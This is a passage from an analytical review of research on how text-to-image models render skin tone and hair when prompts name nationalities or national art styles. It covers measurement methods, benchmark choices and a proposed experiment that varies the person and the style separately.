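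Balestri also found that women measured darker than men, but noticed that the women in the pictures often wore blush or other warm-toned make-up, while the men more often appeared in flatter or cooler light. The mask removes lips but not cheeks, so blush counts as skin. Without the colour correction, warm light and film-like colour grading also made faces measure darker. Make-up and lighting may therefore explain part of the difference between women and men.

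This is plausible, but Balestri did not measure make-up, and the averages for each prompt suggest that it explains only some of the variation.

| Prompt | GPT: women | GPT: mean Monk step | Gemini: women | Gemini: mean Monk step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 3.50 | 86.5% | 4.16 |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 3.52 | 99.0% | 5.14 |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 3.85 | 89.8% | 4.46 |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 3.42 | 99.5% | 4.49 |

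Women wearing makeup were not the main reason for the darker readings. GPT drew almost no women for "human being" and nearly three quarters women for "someone", but the readings for "someone" were slightly lighter. Gemini drew almost only women for both "a person" and "someone", yet the average readings differ by 0.65 of a step. Something else in the wording, or in the scenes it led to, must also have mattered.

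The correction would also need care with drawings. Treating the brightest background as white removes an ochre tint from the whole picture, as intended. But if the artist has put an untinted face in front of gold leaf, treating the gold as white turns the face bluer.

### Places and surnames instead of race

In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) borrowed an idea from anti-discrimination law. US courts have accepted neutral facts that correlate with race, such as a mortgage applicant's neighbourhood, as evidence of discrimination. They therefore wrote prompts that never mention race, such as "A person from Baltimore" or "a person with the last name Charles". They used 50 places, 50 occupations and 50 surnames, and generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models.

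Every prompt also asked for a standard ID photo with a plain background and no artistic effects, so the study varies who the person is while keeping the style fixed. Its place prompts work like nationality prompts but use American places.

The method avoids some of the problems above. No prompt names a race, so the results show what the model associates with a place or a name, not whether it can follow an instruction to draw a Black man. The researchers recorded skin lightness and hue as continuous values instead of sorting skin into six or ten steps, partly because they found neighbouring Monk colours hard to tell apart by sampling pixels. They chose not to define what a fair result would be.

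The study by Mucher and colleagues still relies on racial classification, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned every picture to White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. The researchers checked 300 pictures themselves and measured agreement using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Kappa was 0.786 between two of the researchers and averaged 0.715 between them and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, kappa among all three was only 0.463, so the counts for that group are not very reliable. The researchers acknowledge that lighting and shadow can also distort the skin measurements.

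The study used total variation distance to compare the pictures with census figures. This measure adds up the absolute differences between two sets of shares and halves the sum. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The average distance was 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

By that measure Stable Diffusion did worst, but it also produced the widest range of skin tones. People classified as Black had an average skin lightness of 31.5 in its pictures, compared with 48.0 in Flux's and 50.1 in Imagen's. Two models could therefore draw the same share of Black people but give them very different skin tones.

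Homogenisation needs a separate measure because a group can have the right average but no variety. Mucher and colleagues converted each picture into two lists of numbers, one for its overall look and one for the face alone, and checked how much more alike pictures were within a group than between groups. For people classified as Asian, this gap was larger for the overall look than for the faces in both Stable Diffusion (0.088 against 0.065) and Imagen (0.106 against 0.083). They interpreted this as a sign that style was more uniform than faces. A study of target styles could use both measures, but it would first have to check that the face measure works on drawings.

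### Race classifiers and drawn faces

Software trained on photographs often fails to find drawn faces. In *Measuring Representation of Race, Gender, and Age in Children's Books*, Szasz, Harrison and colleagues ran a standard Google face detector on American prize-winning children's books, and it found 2,957 faces. A detector they had trained on illustrations found 22,198, of which about 7% were probably false alarms. A researcher who used the standard detector would have missed most of the drawn people, and the ones it found were probably those drawn most like photographs.

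Classifying the faces went no better. A classifier trained on FairFace, a large and deliberately balanced set of photographs, is about 94% accurate on that set, but it matched the human label for race on only 40.5% of faces from the books. The team labelled 980 faces and assigned a racial group to 819 of them, including 377 labelled White. If the test faces had the same mix, always answering "White" would have been correct about 46% of the time, more often than the classifier.

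Training on faces from the books raised the accuracy to 54.3%. This is still poor, partly because many drawn characters have no clear race, so there is no correct label for software to learn. Three people labelled each face, and their agreement on race had a kappa of 0.60, lower than for the ID photos. The final label was "unsure" for 161 faces.

National styles would probably make classification errors worse. A classifier might treat large eyes or a brush-drawn outline as a sign of ancestry, just as the labelling software of Girrbach and colleagues may have treated manga drawing as East Asian. It could then report that a Japanese style had changed the apparent ancestry of the people shown when it had changed only how they were drawn.

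Skin colour is easier to measure in a drawing than race is, as long as the result is treated only as a description of colour. Adukia, Eble and colleagues (2023), in *What We Teach about Race and Gender*, measured more than 44,000 faces in children's books. Their software separated the skin from the rest of each face, grouped its pixels into five colours, discarded the two rarest as probable shadow or highlight, and averaged the rest. It then used only L*, so yellow paint and grey pencil don't cause the jumps they cause in ITA.

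The researchers also sorted the faces into human skin colours, greyscale, and non-human colours such as blue and green, and analysed each group separately. This is a good precaution, but their rule for human colours excludes some browns, so it may undercount dark-skinned characters. Measuring only lightness doesn't solve the palette problem either, because the ochre wash in the earlier example still lowers L* from 65 to 55.

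### Coding hair

Researchers measure hair much less often than skin. Mucher and colleagues' table comparing nine earlier audits of image generators has a column for skin tone, which two of the audits measured, but none for hair. In skin studies, hair is mostly a contaminant that the software has to remove.

Hair is hard to measure partly because no single number describes it. It varies in colour, texture and length, and people dye, straighten, cut and cover it. Texture is especially hard to compute because it depends on the hair's outline and the pattern of its strands, not on its average colour. Yet hair may be better evidence than skin of what a model has done. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) notes that a measure of skin colour alone misses hair texture and face shape, which people also use to judge ethnicity. If a model gives every figure tightly coiled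 hair when asked for a Nigerian style, it has changed the people depicted, even if their skin tone stays the same.

A workable coding scheme could record the following.

| Feature | Categories |
|---|---|
| Colour | Black, brown, blond, red, grey or white, unnatural colour |
| Texture | Straight, wavy, curly, tightly coiled |
| Length | Shaved or very short, above the chin, chin to shoulder, below the shoulder |
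| Arrangement | Loose, tied up, braided, locs, other |
| Covering | None, partial, complete |

Each of the first four features also needs "hidden" and "unclear" as separate answers. A head wrap hides the hair, while a flat black shape in an ink drawing shows the hair's colour and length but not its texture. If coders had to guess, they would probably rely on the rest of the picture and record a woman's hair as straight because she is wearing a kimono. Showing coders only the head and not telling them the prompt both reduce this problem. At least two people should code each picture, and the study should report their agreement for each feature, because colour will probably be much easier to code than texture.

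Materials affect hair as they affect skin. In a black ink drawing, hair may be dark only because the ink is black. Comparing Japanese-style ink drawings with ink drawings requested without naming a country helps show how much the word "Japanese" affects hair color. If 95% of the women in the first group have black hair and 90% in the second group do, the word has had little effect.

### Choosing a benchmark

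A measured share can be judged only by comparing it with another number. Suppose a model draws "a person reading, in the style of an American children's book" 400 times, and coders see 75% of the people as White. The other figures for the United States come from Adukia and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Expected White share | Verdict on 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Census estimate for 2019 (White and not Latinx) | 60% | 15 points too high |
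| Equal shares for four groups | 25% | 50 points too high |
| Famous people named in mainstream prize-winning books | Over 90% | At least 15 points too low |
| The user's wording | None stated | Depends on the same prompt without "American" |

The same pictures show too many White people or too few, depending on the row. Total variation distance would not show all of this disagreement, because it measures the size of a difference but not its direction. For example, 75% is 15 points from both 60% and 90%.

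A benchmark of equal shares depends on how many groups the researcher recognises. With two groups, the expected share is 50%. A census usually counts race, ethnicity or citizenship, not skin tone or curly hair. It also describes the present, which may be the wrong standard for a historical style. Mucher and colleagues note that 5% of US lawyers are Black and ask whether a model should reproduce that figure or show a more equal future. They leave the answer to the schools and institutions that choose the models.

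The mix of skin tones in an art tradition depends on which works are counted. The 90% in the table is a share of people named in the text, not of drawn faces. For drawn faces in American children's books, Adukia and colleagues report skin tone in three bands. In books that won the two oldest and best-known American prizes, about 40% of faces were in the lighter band and almost half were in the medium one, so little more than a tenth were in the darker band. In books that won prizes for portraying particular groups, such as African Americans, about 40% were in the darker band. A model that put a quarter of its faces in the darker band would have about twice the share found in the first set of books and far less than the share found in the second.

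The user's wording is the best benchmark for judging whether a *style* word has changed the people in an image, because nobody has to decide what Americans look like. If the prompt specifies "a Black girl", the expected share of Black girls is 100%, regardless of census figures. If the prompt doesn't specify the person's appearance, adding a style should not change who appears. But a model that draws white people 96% of the time with or without the style word would pass this test, so a study also needs another benchmark to judge the default.

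### Changing the style without changing the person

An experiment on how image generators assign skin tone and hair has to vary the style and the person separately. In the simplest version, researchers change only the style named in the prompt, then change only the description of the person. The medium should stay the same throughout, because otherwise an apparent difference between Swedish and Japanese styles could be a difference between oil paint and woodblock prints.

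| First prompt | Second prompt | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| "A woman, watercolour" | "A woman, Nigerian-style watercolour" | What the style word does when the person is open |
| "A woman, watercolour" | "A Nigerian woman, watercolour" | What the nationality does |
| "A Swedish woman, watercolour" | "A Swedish woman, Nigerian-style watercolour" | Whether the style overrides a stated nationality |
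| "A Nigerian woman, watercolour" | "A Nigerian woman, Swedish-style watercolour" | The same in the other direction |

If the first two comparisons give similar results, the model handles a request for a style much like a request for a nationality. A stricter test would specify the features in the prompt, such as "a woman with pale skin and straight red hair". Coders can then count how often the images in each style match the description.

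If a prompt can name one of three countries or none for the person, and likewise for the style, there are 16 combinations. When about half the women in each of two combinations have dark hair, the difference between the two shares has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 100 pictures per combination, and about 7 points with 400. At 400 per combination, the experiment needs 6,400 pictures from each model, four times as many as Balestri made with each.

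Generating more pictures from a single prompt doesn't correct for quirks in its wording. GPT drew 36% women for "a person" and 72% for "someone", although most users would treat the two as interchangeable. Researchers should therefore divide the pictures in each cell among several phrasings, using the same phrasings in every cell. If the system rewrites prompts, they should save the rewritten text or turn rewriting off. If they can do neither, their result applies to the whole system, not the image model alone.

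The experiment still has to distinguish darker skin from a darker palette. One check would be to put a white cup in every scene. If the cup turns ochre along with the face, the palette has probably changed, but if the cup stays white while the face darkens, the model has more likely drawn a person with darker skin. Hair texture is another check, because a change in palette can't turn straight hair into coiled hair.

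When an image editor converts a picture, the original establishes what the person looks like, so raters or software can compare the two versions. *True to Tone* (2026) measures how well virtual characters match photographs of real people by taking the absolute difference between their ITA values. That method would give an error of about 36 degrees for the woman under the ochre wash, although only the paint had changed.

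## How people look when the prompt names their nationality

Most of the evidence about countries, skin and hair comes from nationality prompts such as "a photo of a Nigerian person". Researchers who use these prompts vary the person described and usually ask for a photograph every time. Their results can show that a model links the word "Nigerian" to a certain skin tone or hairstyle, but not whether it makes the same link when "Nigerian" describes only the manner of painting. The evidence is therefore indirect for style words.

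Dark skin is a sensible response to "a Nigerian woman", but a model makes a mistake if the skin is far too dark or too light, or if it gives a hundred women the same complexion. When "Nigerian" describes only the style, any systematic change in a woman's skin is a mistake because the user didn't ask for it.

### The nationality of an unspecified person

The early studies mostly used Stable Diffusion, which researchers could run themselves. Newer versions have long since replaced the ones they tested, so the numbers are out of date.

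In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) asked which countries' people most resembled the pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made of "a person". They wrote 136 prompts, such as "a front-facing photo of a person from Egypt", covering 27 countries and six continents, and generated 50 pictures for each. To compare two prompts, they paired each picture from one with each picture from the other, used CLIP to score how alike each pair was, and averaged the 2,500 scores.

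| Pictures of "a person from ..." | Similarity to pictures of "a person" |
|---|---|
| USA | 0.77 |
| UK | 0.76 |
| Australia | 0.74 |
| Germany | 0.71 |
| Japan | 0.47 |
| Mexico | 0.47 |
| India | 0.43 |
| Nigeria | 0.39 |
| Ethiopia | 0.34 |
| Papua New Guinea | 0.31 |

Ghosh and Caliskan also looked at the pictures. People had light skin when the prompt named no country or one at the top of the table, and dark skin when it named one at the bottom. The scores must reflect more than skin tone, such as face shape, clothing or something else in the picture, because Japan has the same score as Mexico and is barely above India.

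CLIP has its own biases, which could have influenced the scores. Ghosh and Caliskan answered that Stable Diffusion uses CLIP internally, so the measurement and the model share the same biases. This defence is weak for version 2.1, whose main innovation was replacing CLIP with another text encoder, OpenCLIP, according to *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025). Better evidence for the scores is that they agreed closely with the researchers' own ratings of how similar the pictures looked.

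Prompts that named a continent often produced people who looked as if they came from only part of it. "A person from Asia" looked much more like a person from China (0.73) or Japan (0.72) than one from India (0.49) or Bangladesh (0.42). "A person from Africa" looked much more like a person from Nigeria (0.73) than one from Egypt (0.30), and "a person from Oceania" looked much more like a person from Australia (0.77) than one from Papua New Guinea (0.31). *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) also describes a "geographic reductionism" in the "Asian" faces drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5. Prompts for an "African" or "Asian" style rely on words with the same problem.

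More recent models still produce mostly white people by default. When the prompt named no nationality, software classified more than 96% of the people in Balestri's pictures from Gemini and GPT as white. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found too many white faces in the output of most Chinese models as well, although about 90% of the faces from one of them, Hunyuan, were Asian. Prompting in Chinese didn't correct this, and Hunyuan, Qwen and Wan2.1 produced a higher share of white faces with Chinese prompts than with English ones. Writing a prompt in a country's language therefore doesn't have the same effect as naming a nationality.

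### One type of person per country

*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) tested how Stable Diffusion 1.4 depicts people of 135 nationalities. The researchers started with an existing collection of stereotypes about nationalities, such as Mexicans and sombreros, and kept the 385 attributes that all their annotators agreed a picture could show. The model made 15 pictures per nationality, 2,025 in all. Three annotators looked at each picture without knowing the nationality and ticked the attributes they saw. Half the options were stereotypes of that nationality, and the others were chosen at random from the rest of the list.

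On average, a stereotypical attribute was three times as likely to appear as a random one. The figures for single countries are much less reliable. The ratio was 27 for Nigerians. It was infinite for Swedes and Danes because annotators never ticked a random attribute for them, which can easily happen with 15 pictures.

The ratio is also hard to interpret for skin colour. Annotators often saw "dark" in the pictures of Sudanese people and "brown" in those of Mexicans and Indians. Both words are in the collection of stereotypes, but they also describe many real people from those countries, so a tick for "dark" could be for a caricature or an ordinary portrait.

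In a second experiment, Jha and colleagues compared the default pictures of each nationality with pictures from prompts that added a stereotypical attribute ("a skinny Ethiopian person") or a non-stereotypical one ("a rich Ethiopian person"). For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default was closer to the stereotypical pictures. If the stereotypes had no influence, one would expect this for only about half. The count doesn't show how large the differences were or directly show whether the model followed the added words.

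In one example, the default picture of a Bangladeshi person looked very similar to the pictures of "a poor Bangladeshi person" and "a rich Bangladeshi person", while adding "poor" or "rich" to "a Swiss person" visibly changed the result. More generally, for nationalities from the global South, pictures prompted with stereotypical words closely resembled those prompted with non-stereotypical words. This suggests that the extra word often had little effect.

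Image generators can also ignore a stated skin colour. Rest of World reported that when researchers asked Stable Diffusion for "a poor white person", many of the people in the images still appeared to be Black. The prompt named no country, but the result shows how a strong association can override an explicit description.

A 2023 Rest of World test of Midjourney illustrates how narrowly an image generator can depict a nationality. Journalists generated 3,000 pictures for six countries (China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States), of which 1,200 came from prompts for "a person" or "a woman" and the rest from prompts for houses, streets and food. Of the 100 pictures of "an Indian person", 99 seemed to show a man and 92 included a turban or similar headwear. Ninety-nine of the 100 Mexicans wore a sombrero or similar hat, and every picture of "an American person" included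 a US flag.

Almost all the Indians in the images looked over 60 and had grey or white hair. Sangeeta Kamat, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Rest of World that many of the men resembled a sadhu, a kind of Hindu holy man. Their hair colour therefore had more to do with age than with ancestry, and headwear hid much of their hair. If a prompt with the phrase "in Indian style" produces the same type of man, he will have white hair too.

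The Nigerian pictures were also very similar. Doyin Atewologun, who runs a leadership consultancy, said they did not show the full range of Nigerian skin tones or the country's religious differences. Rest of World published no count of skin tones, so this is an expert's impression of the 100 pictures.

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) found that Stable Diffusion showed nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. Their prompts varied race, not nationality or artistic style.

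Ghosh and Caliskan concluded that pictures of people from Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia were much more homogeneous than pictures of people from the United States and the United Kingdom, because their variance was less than 0.01, compared with 0.1 to 0.12. Yet "a person from Papua New Guinea" and "a man from Papua New Guinea" had a similarity of only 0.31, which is surprisingly low if nearly all the Papua New Guineans looked alike. The variance may have measured how much the similarity scores differed from each other, in which case a low value could also mean that the pictures were all about equally dissimilar.

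### Skin tone in three versions of one model

Wilson and colleagues measured the skin of people in pictures made by Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL. Their prompts covered 93 identities from a list of stigmatised groups, ranging from people with psoriasis to people with a criminal record, and another prompt asked for a person with none of these identities. Each model made 50 pictures per prompt. All the prompts asked for a front-facing colour photo in daylight with a neutral background, which should reduce differences in lighting.

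Software then found the skin in each picture and calculated its lightness, L*, and its hue. To measure variety, the researchers compared the skin in each picture with the average skin colour for the same prompt, using ΔE, which estimates how different two colours look to people. At values below 5, viewers may notice little or no difference.

Seven of the identities were racial or ethnic: Asian American, Black or African American, Latina or Latino, Middle Eastern, multiracial, Native American and South Asian. These are mostly categories used in the United States. The prompts vary the person, so they don't test nationality directly or style at all.

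| | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SD XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness: racial and ethnic identities | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 |
| Lightness: no identity stated | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Variety (ΔE): racial and ethnic identities | 7.2 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Variety (ΔE): no identity stated | 8.0 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Variety (ΔE): average of all 93 identities | 8.2 | 8.4 | 4.6 |

SD XL produced darker and less varied skin than version 1.5, even for a person with no stated identity. Skin darkened more for the racial and ethnic identities than the average for all 93 identities. Their skin was 4.6 points darker than that of the person with no stated identity in version 1.5 and 9.4 points darker in SD XL, so naming one of these groups changed skin tone more in the newer model.

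Skin darkened especially in images from prompts about Black or African American people, where its average lightness fell from 45.9 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 32.7 in SD XL. Mucher and colleagues found similarly dark skin for people classified as Black in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but much lighter skin in Flux and Imagen. Very dark skin may therefore be more typical of Stable Diffusion than of image generators in general, although the two studies used different prompts.

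Wilson and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion makes skin tones more uniform for racial and ethnic identities than for other groups. That holds for version 1.5 and, by a smaller margin, for version 2.1, but not for SD XL, where skin tones for racial and ethnic identities were slightly more varied than average. By SD XL, however, variety had fallen so far for almost every group that the differences between groups matter less than the low variety overall.

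SD XL's range was also narrower than that of real photographs. The standard deviation of lightness was 8.2 across all its pictures, compared with 10.1 to 12.0 in three collections of real faces. Those collections contain too few people with darker skin, so the gap between SD XL and real populations is probably larger.

The paper's conclusion about hypodescent, the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the group with lower status, also needs more support. Wilson and colleagues base it on their finding that versions 2.1 and XL drew multiracial people with dark skin, which they defined as a lightness of 60 or less. But both versions also drew the person with no stated identity with a lightness below 60. Evidence of hypodescent would have to show that multiracial people's skin tone was clearly closer to that of the darker parent group than to that of the lighter one.

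### Too dark and too light

The same model can give people of one nationality quite different skin tones depending on whether the prompt asks for a "person" or a "woman". Rest of World compared its Midjourney pictures with the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin tone and found that the median "woman" was at least two steps lighter than the median "person" for China, India, Indonesia and Mexico.

Sex and age probably both contributed to the large gap in four of the countries. Outside the United States, most of the "persons" were men, and in most countries the men looked over 60, while most of the women looked between 18 and 40. The American results fit this explanation, because 94 of the 100 American "persons" were women and the United States is not among the four countries. But Nigeria isn't either, even though most of its "persons" were men.

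A country's name can change the average skin tone in a set of images by changing the age and sex of the people shown. If "Indian" makes a model draw old men, for example, the average can darken without any change in how the model draws Indians of a given age and sex. Researchers who compare countries should therefore specify age and sex in the prompt or at least report them.

In *Imagining the Far East*, Lan, An and colleagues (2025) asked 36 East Asians (20 Chinese, nine Korean and seven Japanese) to make pictures of "an attractive East Asian woman" with DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6 and Stable Diffusion 3. The participants wrote their own prompts, some of which named a country, and explained in interviews what seemed biased to them. They were satisfied with 43.7% of the 675 pictures they made, and none got a satisfactory picture on the first attempt.

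Participants complained 15 times that skin was too tanned or brown and 12 times that it was "porcelain," meaning unnaturally smooth and sometimes as pale as a doll's. One Chinese participant thought a woman drawn by DALL-E looked as if she had Black and White ancestry.

These judgements don't establish how accurate the pictures were, because the task was to draw an attractive woman and fair skin was one of the features participants mentioned most often when describing their ideal. A picture could therefore be too dark for a participant's taste and still show a common East Asian skin tone. Some participants also objected that a woman looked Thai or Southeast Asian. That is an error if the prompt included "Korean", but otherwise it depends on what the viewer expected.

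The participant who mentioned Black and White ancestry also complained about hair in DALL-E's pictures: "All have straight, black, long hair". Lan and colleagues counted only four reports of long hair, the fewest for any of the 18 kinds of bias they identified. The complaint, which is about homogenisation, is still reasonable. Straight black hair is common in East Asia and is not a mistake in any one picture, but many East Asian women wear their hair short.

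Participants noticed mixed-up national signs more often, with 22 reports. A Japanese participant who wanted a Japanese woman got one in what looked like hanfu, traditional Chinese dress. A Korean participant received pictures with umbrellas that looked "entirely Japanese". The models evidently mixed up the three countries' clothes and objects. We can't tell from this whether they also blended the countries' faces or hair, which viewers would find harder to recognise because the populations overlap so much in appearance.

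*AI-Generated Images for representing Individuals* (Ahrend, Döge and colleagues, 2025) describes how designers in Germany used Midjourney 5.2 to illustrate European statistics about depression for a science magazine. In contrast to the very dark skin in SD XL, prompts with the word "African" produced light-skinned figures until the team added descriptions such as "African American", "ultra short hair" and "dark skin". They reported no counts, and because they added several descriptions, it is unclear which of them made the difference.

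This case is also more relevant to style than the others, because the published prompt for a dark-skinned figure specified both a person and a style. It included "cinematic deakins style", after the cinematographer Roger Deakins, and described a figure seen from behind in a misty seascape. Ahrend and colleagues acknowledged that referring to a white filmmaker's work could introduce the biases of Western cinema. If the prompts that failed included the same style, it may have helped override the word "African".

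But there are simpler explanations. The team found that Midjourney tended to draw young, slim, light-skinned people in general, and mist can make skin look paler. Generating the same figures in a clear scene that shows their skin, with and without the reference to Deakins, would help separate these causes.

Guidance might explain why one generator makes a group's skin too dark. In another generator, the light-skinned default or other words in the prompt may outweigh a weak association between the group and dark skin. Neither Wilson and colleagues nor Ahrend and colleagues tested these explanations.

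### Tests of current models

In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. Their prompts combined a group, a sex and an occupation, as in "a Nigerian female nurse". Eight of the 14 groups were nationalities: American, Brazilian, Ethiopian, German, Indian, Korean, Mexican and Nigerian. Each generator produced 80 pictures per group, for a total of 2,160 per nationality.

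The main outcome was attractiveness, which the researchers scored with three automated measures. Two were trained to predict human ratings, and the third came from a model that labels facial attributes in celebrity photos. Faces from Nigerian prompts had the lowest average on all three. On the two main measures, they scored below faces from White prompts in all 27 generators.

Automated measures can be biased too, so Alvero and colleagues also applied them to photographs of real people. In those photographs, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 on one main measure and 0.38 on the other, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 for generated faces. The measures' bias toward White faces therefore doesn't explain the whole gap in generated faces. People also rated some of the pictures, but the published comparison of their ratings covers six broad racial and ethnic categories, so the ranking of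 nationalities depends on the automated scores.

The most useful result for skin and hair is that nationalities scored differently from the broader groups they belong to. Nigerian faces scored below Black ones, Indian below South Asian and Mexican below Hispanic or Latino, while Korean faces scored above East Asian ones on both main measures. The generators evidently draw different faces for "Nigerian" and "Black", so results for broad groups, such as those of Wilson and colleagues, may not apply to nationality prompts.

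Alvero and colleagues used skin and hair only as control variables. After they adjusted for age, skin lightness, facial fat and blur, 94% to 97% of the gap between White and Nigerian faces remained on the two main measures. Adding 38 more facial attributes, including hair, makeup and facial hair, left 77% of the gap on one measure and 88% on the other. The gap disappeared on the third measure, but that result is hard to interpret because the same model produced both the added attributes and the score.

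The first adjustment had little effect, which suggests that the scores did not depend mainly on skin tone. But this kind of adjustment works poorly when groups hardly overlap. If a generator gives almost every White person light skin and almost every Nigerian dark skin, there are few people of similar skin tone to compare.

Alvero and colleagues already estimated the lightness of the faces. Reporting the average and spread of these estimates for each nationality and generator would show whether current models still have the problems that Wilson and colleagues found in SD XL, a model from 2023. The attractiveness scores can't show this, because a group's score could change while its skin and hair stayed the same.

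Other recent work examines what models put on or around a person, as Alsudais did with dress. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) lists words associated with different countries in rewritten prompts. The words for Sweden include "snow", "winter" and "pine", and those for Saudi Arabia include "desert", "abaya" and "ghutra", a men's headdress.

None of the words listed for these two countries describes skin or hair, but some could still affect them. A ghutra covers most of a man's hair, and Lu's results suggest that snow may make skin paler. Researchers who search the rewritten prompts only for words about skin would miss these causes.

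## How people look in new pictures drawn in a national style

If Japanese artists usually draw women with a certain skin tone and hair, a model that does the same when asked for "a woman, in Japanese style" may only be following the style. How well it has answered the request therefore depends partly on how those artists draw women.

### Skin and hair as conventions

Some conventions come from the material. On Benin's plaques, for example, all skin is the colour of the copper alloy. If a model draws a dark-skinned man in full colour when asked for the style of a Benin plaque, his skin tone does not come from the plaques.

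Some features of old portraits reflect the fashions of the period rather than the painter's brushwork. *Biases in Generative Art*, a 2020 study of AI art tools, describes software that changes the apparent gender of people in old portraits. The software misclassified long-haired young men as women and "translated" them into men with beards. The painters had shown how young men wore their hair at the time.

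Anime is harder to classify. Scholars call many of its characters *mukokuseki* ("nationless" or "stateless") because they look more like abstract human figures than like Japanese people. Liu, Pei and Zhu (2026), in *From Pixels to Personas*, add that this depends on the creator and genre. They collected more than 126,000 character portraits from a fan website, covering anime released between 1917 and 2025, and found that softer or sexualised female features had become more prominent since the 2000s. The faces typical of "anime style" therefore vary by decade. Long, stylish hair was among the features associated with popularity on the site, whose users are mostly Western. Popular characters presumably appear in more fan art, so image generators may learn their hair better than that of the average character.

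Anime also includes dark-skinned characters. *The effect of animated Sci-Fi characters' racial presentation on narrative engagement* (Lu, Green and Alon, 2023) gives examples such as Yoruichi Shihouin from *Bleach*, whose brown skin and ambiguous features make it hard to say more about her race than that she isn't white. Some of these characters also have vividly coloured hair and eyes.

Picture books made in Japan for Japanese children may not show people who look Japanese to everyone. *An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?* (2024), a study of adapting pictures for other cultures, includes a comment from its evaluation for Japan that characters in such books tend to have "American-leaning faces". This is only one impression, but it suggests that a realistic Japanese face could be wrong for a picture requested in the style of these books.

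### Who sees what in an anime face

Sailor Moon is a Japanese schoolgirl with blonde hair and blue eyes. Japan Sociology's *The Faces of Race in Anime* cites a 2002 article by Terry Kawashima, who wrote that the character looks white to some viewers and Japanese to others because culture conditions people to read race into pictures in particular ways.

The disagreement became public when the artist Silverjow redrew Sailor Moon to look more like himself, and many English-speaking Twitter users took the result for an Asian stereotype. In *Why Blonde-Haired, Blue-Eyed Sailor Moon Is Neither White Nor Japanese*, the manga scholar Rachel Thorn says "a lifetime of conditioning" has tricked viewers into thinking anime characters look white. Pellitteri (2023) worries that such misreadings by viewers and by foreign producers and scholars are gradually erasing anime's Japanese origin.

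Lu and colleagues describe one explanation for the disagreement, the Own Race Projection theory. Under this theory, viewers who can't tell a character's race tend to assume it is their own, because their own race comes to mind most easily. White coders would then label more anime faces white, and Japanese coders would label more of them Japanese. Research on ambiguous human faces supports this only in part. Black viewers were more likely to place such faces in their own group, but white viewers were more likely to place them outside it.

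Viewers from different countries also disagree about skin tone, which might seem more objective than race. *What is socially constructed about race?* compared how people in Sweden and Japan judged the same real faces. Swedish respondents generally saw lighter skin in all non-white groups, while Japanese respondents tended to see darker skin, particularly in people who identified as Latino or Asian. Swedish and Japanese laboratories could therefore report different skin tones for the same generated pictures. A study of Swedish and Japanese styles should use coders from both countries, or at least have all coders match skin tones to a printed colour scale.

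### Part of the style or an assumption about people

A typical figure is arguably part of a style, since a style is more than lines and colours. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024), a study of prompts written for Stable Diffusion, notes that an artist's name brings facial features, outfits and accessories into a picture as well as brushstrokes. The study offers no measurements of this, but the point is plausible. A user who names Irakli Nadar, an artist known for soft, anime-like portraits of women, is asking for faces like the ones in those portraits.

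The same reasoning applies to a national tradition. If its artists drew a certain kind of face for centuries, replacing that face with an even mix of complexions would impose an outsider's standard on their work. It would be just as wrong to change anime characters' blonde hair to black on the grounds that the characters are supposed to be Japanese. Pellitteri's concern about erasure applies to both changes.

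The opposing case starts from the fact that artists can distinguish between people without changing style, as Benin's metalworkers did with the Portuguese. Dastagir's doctoral thesis, *Representations of South Asians in Japanese Animation*, examines anime's racial markers and stereotypes for South Asians. If anime's ordinary figures had no nationality, its artists would have less need for special markers. In *Blonde is the new Japanese*, Antononoka (2016) found little research on race in mainstream manga, and the existing work focused on manga as overcoming race. That focus may have made the assumptions in the drawings harder to notice.

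On this view, artists in a national tradition mostly depicted their own people because those were their neighbours and customers. Someone who asks for a portrait of a Swedish family in a Nigerian style would be right to complain if the people in the picture didn't look like that family.

Both arguments are right about some features. One way to sort them is to ask whether artists in the tradition keep a feature when they draw a foreigner. Anime's large eyes would often pass this test and so belong to the style. Black hair would usually fail it, as would a particular skin colour, unless the material leaves the artist no choice. A single picture can still include a feature that fails the test, but the generator should drop it when the prompt describes someone without it, and shouldn't include it every time when the prompt doesn't say what the person looks like.

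### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have changed only the national style in a text prompt and counted the skin tones or hair in the resulting pictures. It is therefore unknown how often "in Nigerian style" darkens a woman's skin or "in Swedish style" makes her blonde. Measuring this would take an experiment that varies the person and the style separately, which nationality studies don't do.

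*DrawL* (2024) used a similar method to test whether the dialect of a prompt affects the people in the picture. The two prompts in each of its 1,821 pairs meant the same thing, but only one used a construction from African American English. Stable Diffusion made four pictures for each prompt, about 14,500 in all, and software matched the people's skin to the Monk scale. Changing the dialect altered the distribution of skin tones, although neither prompt specified what the person looked like.

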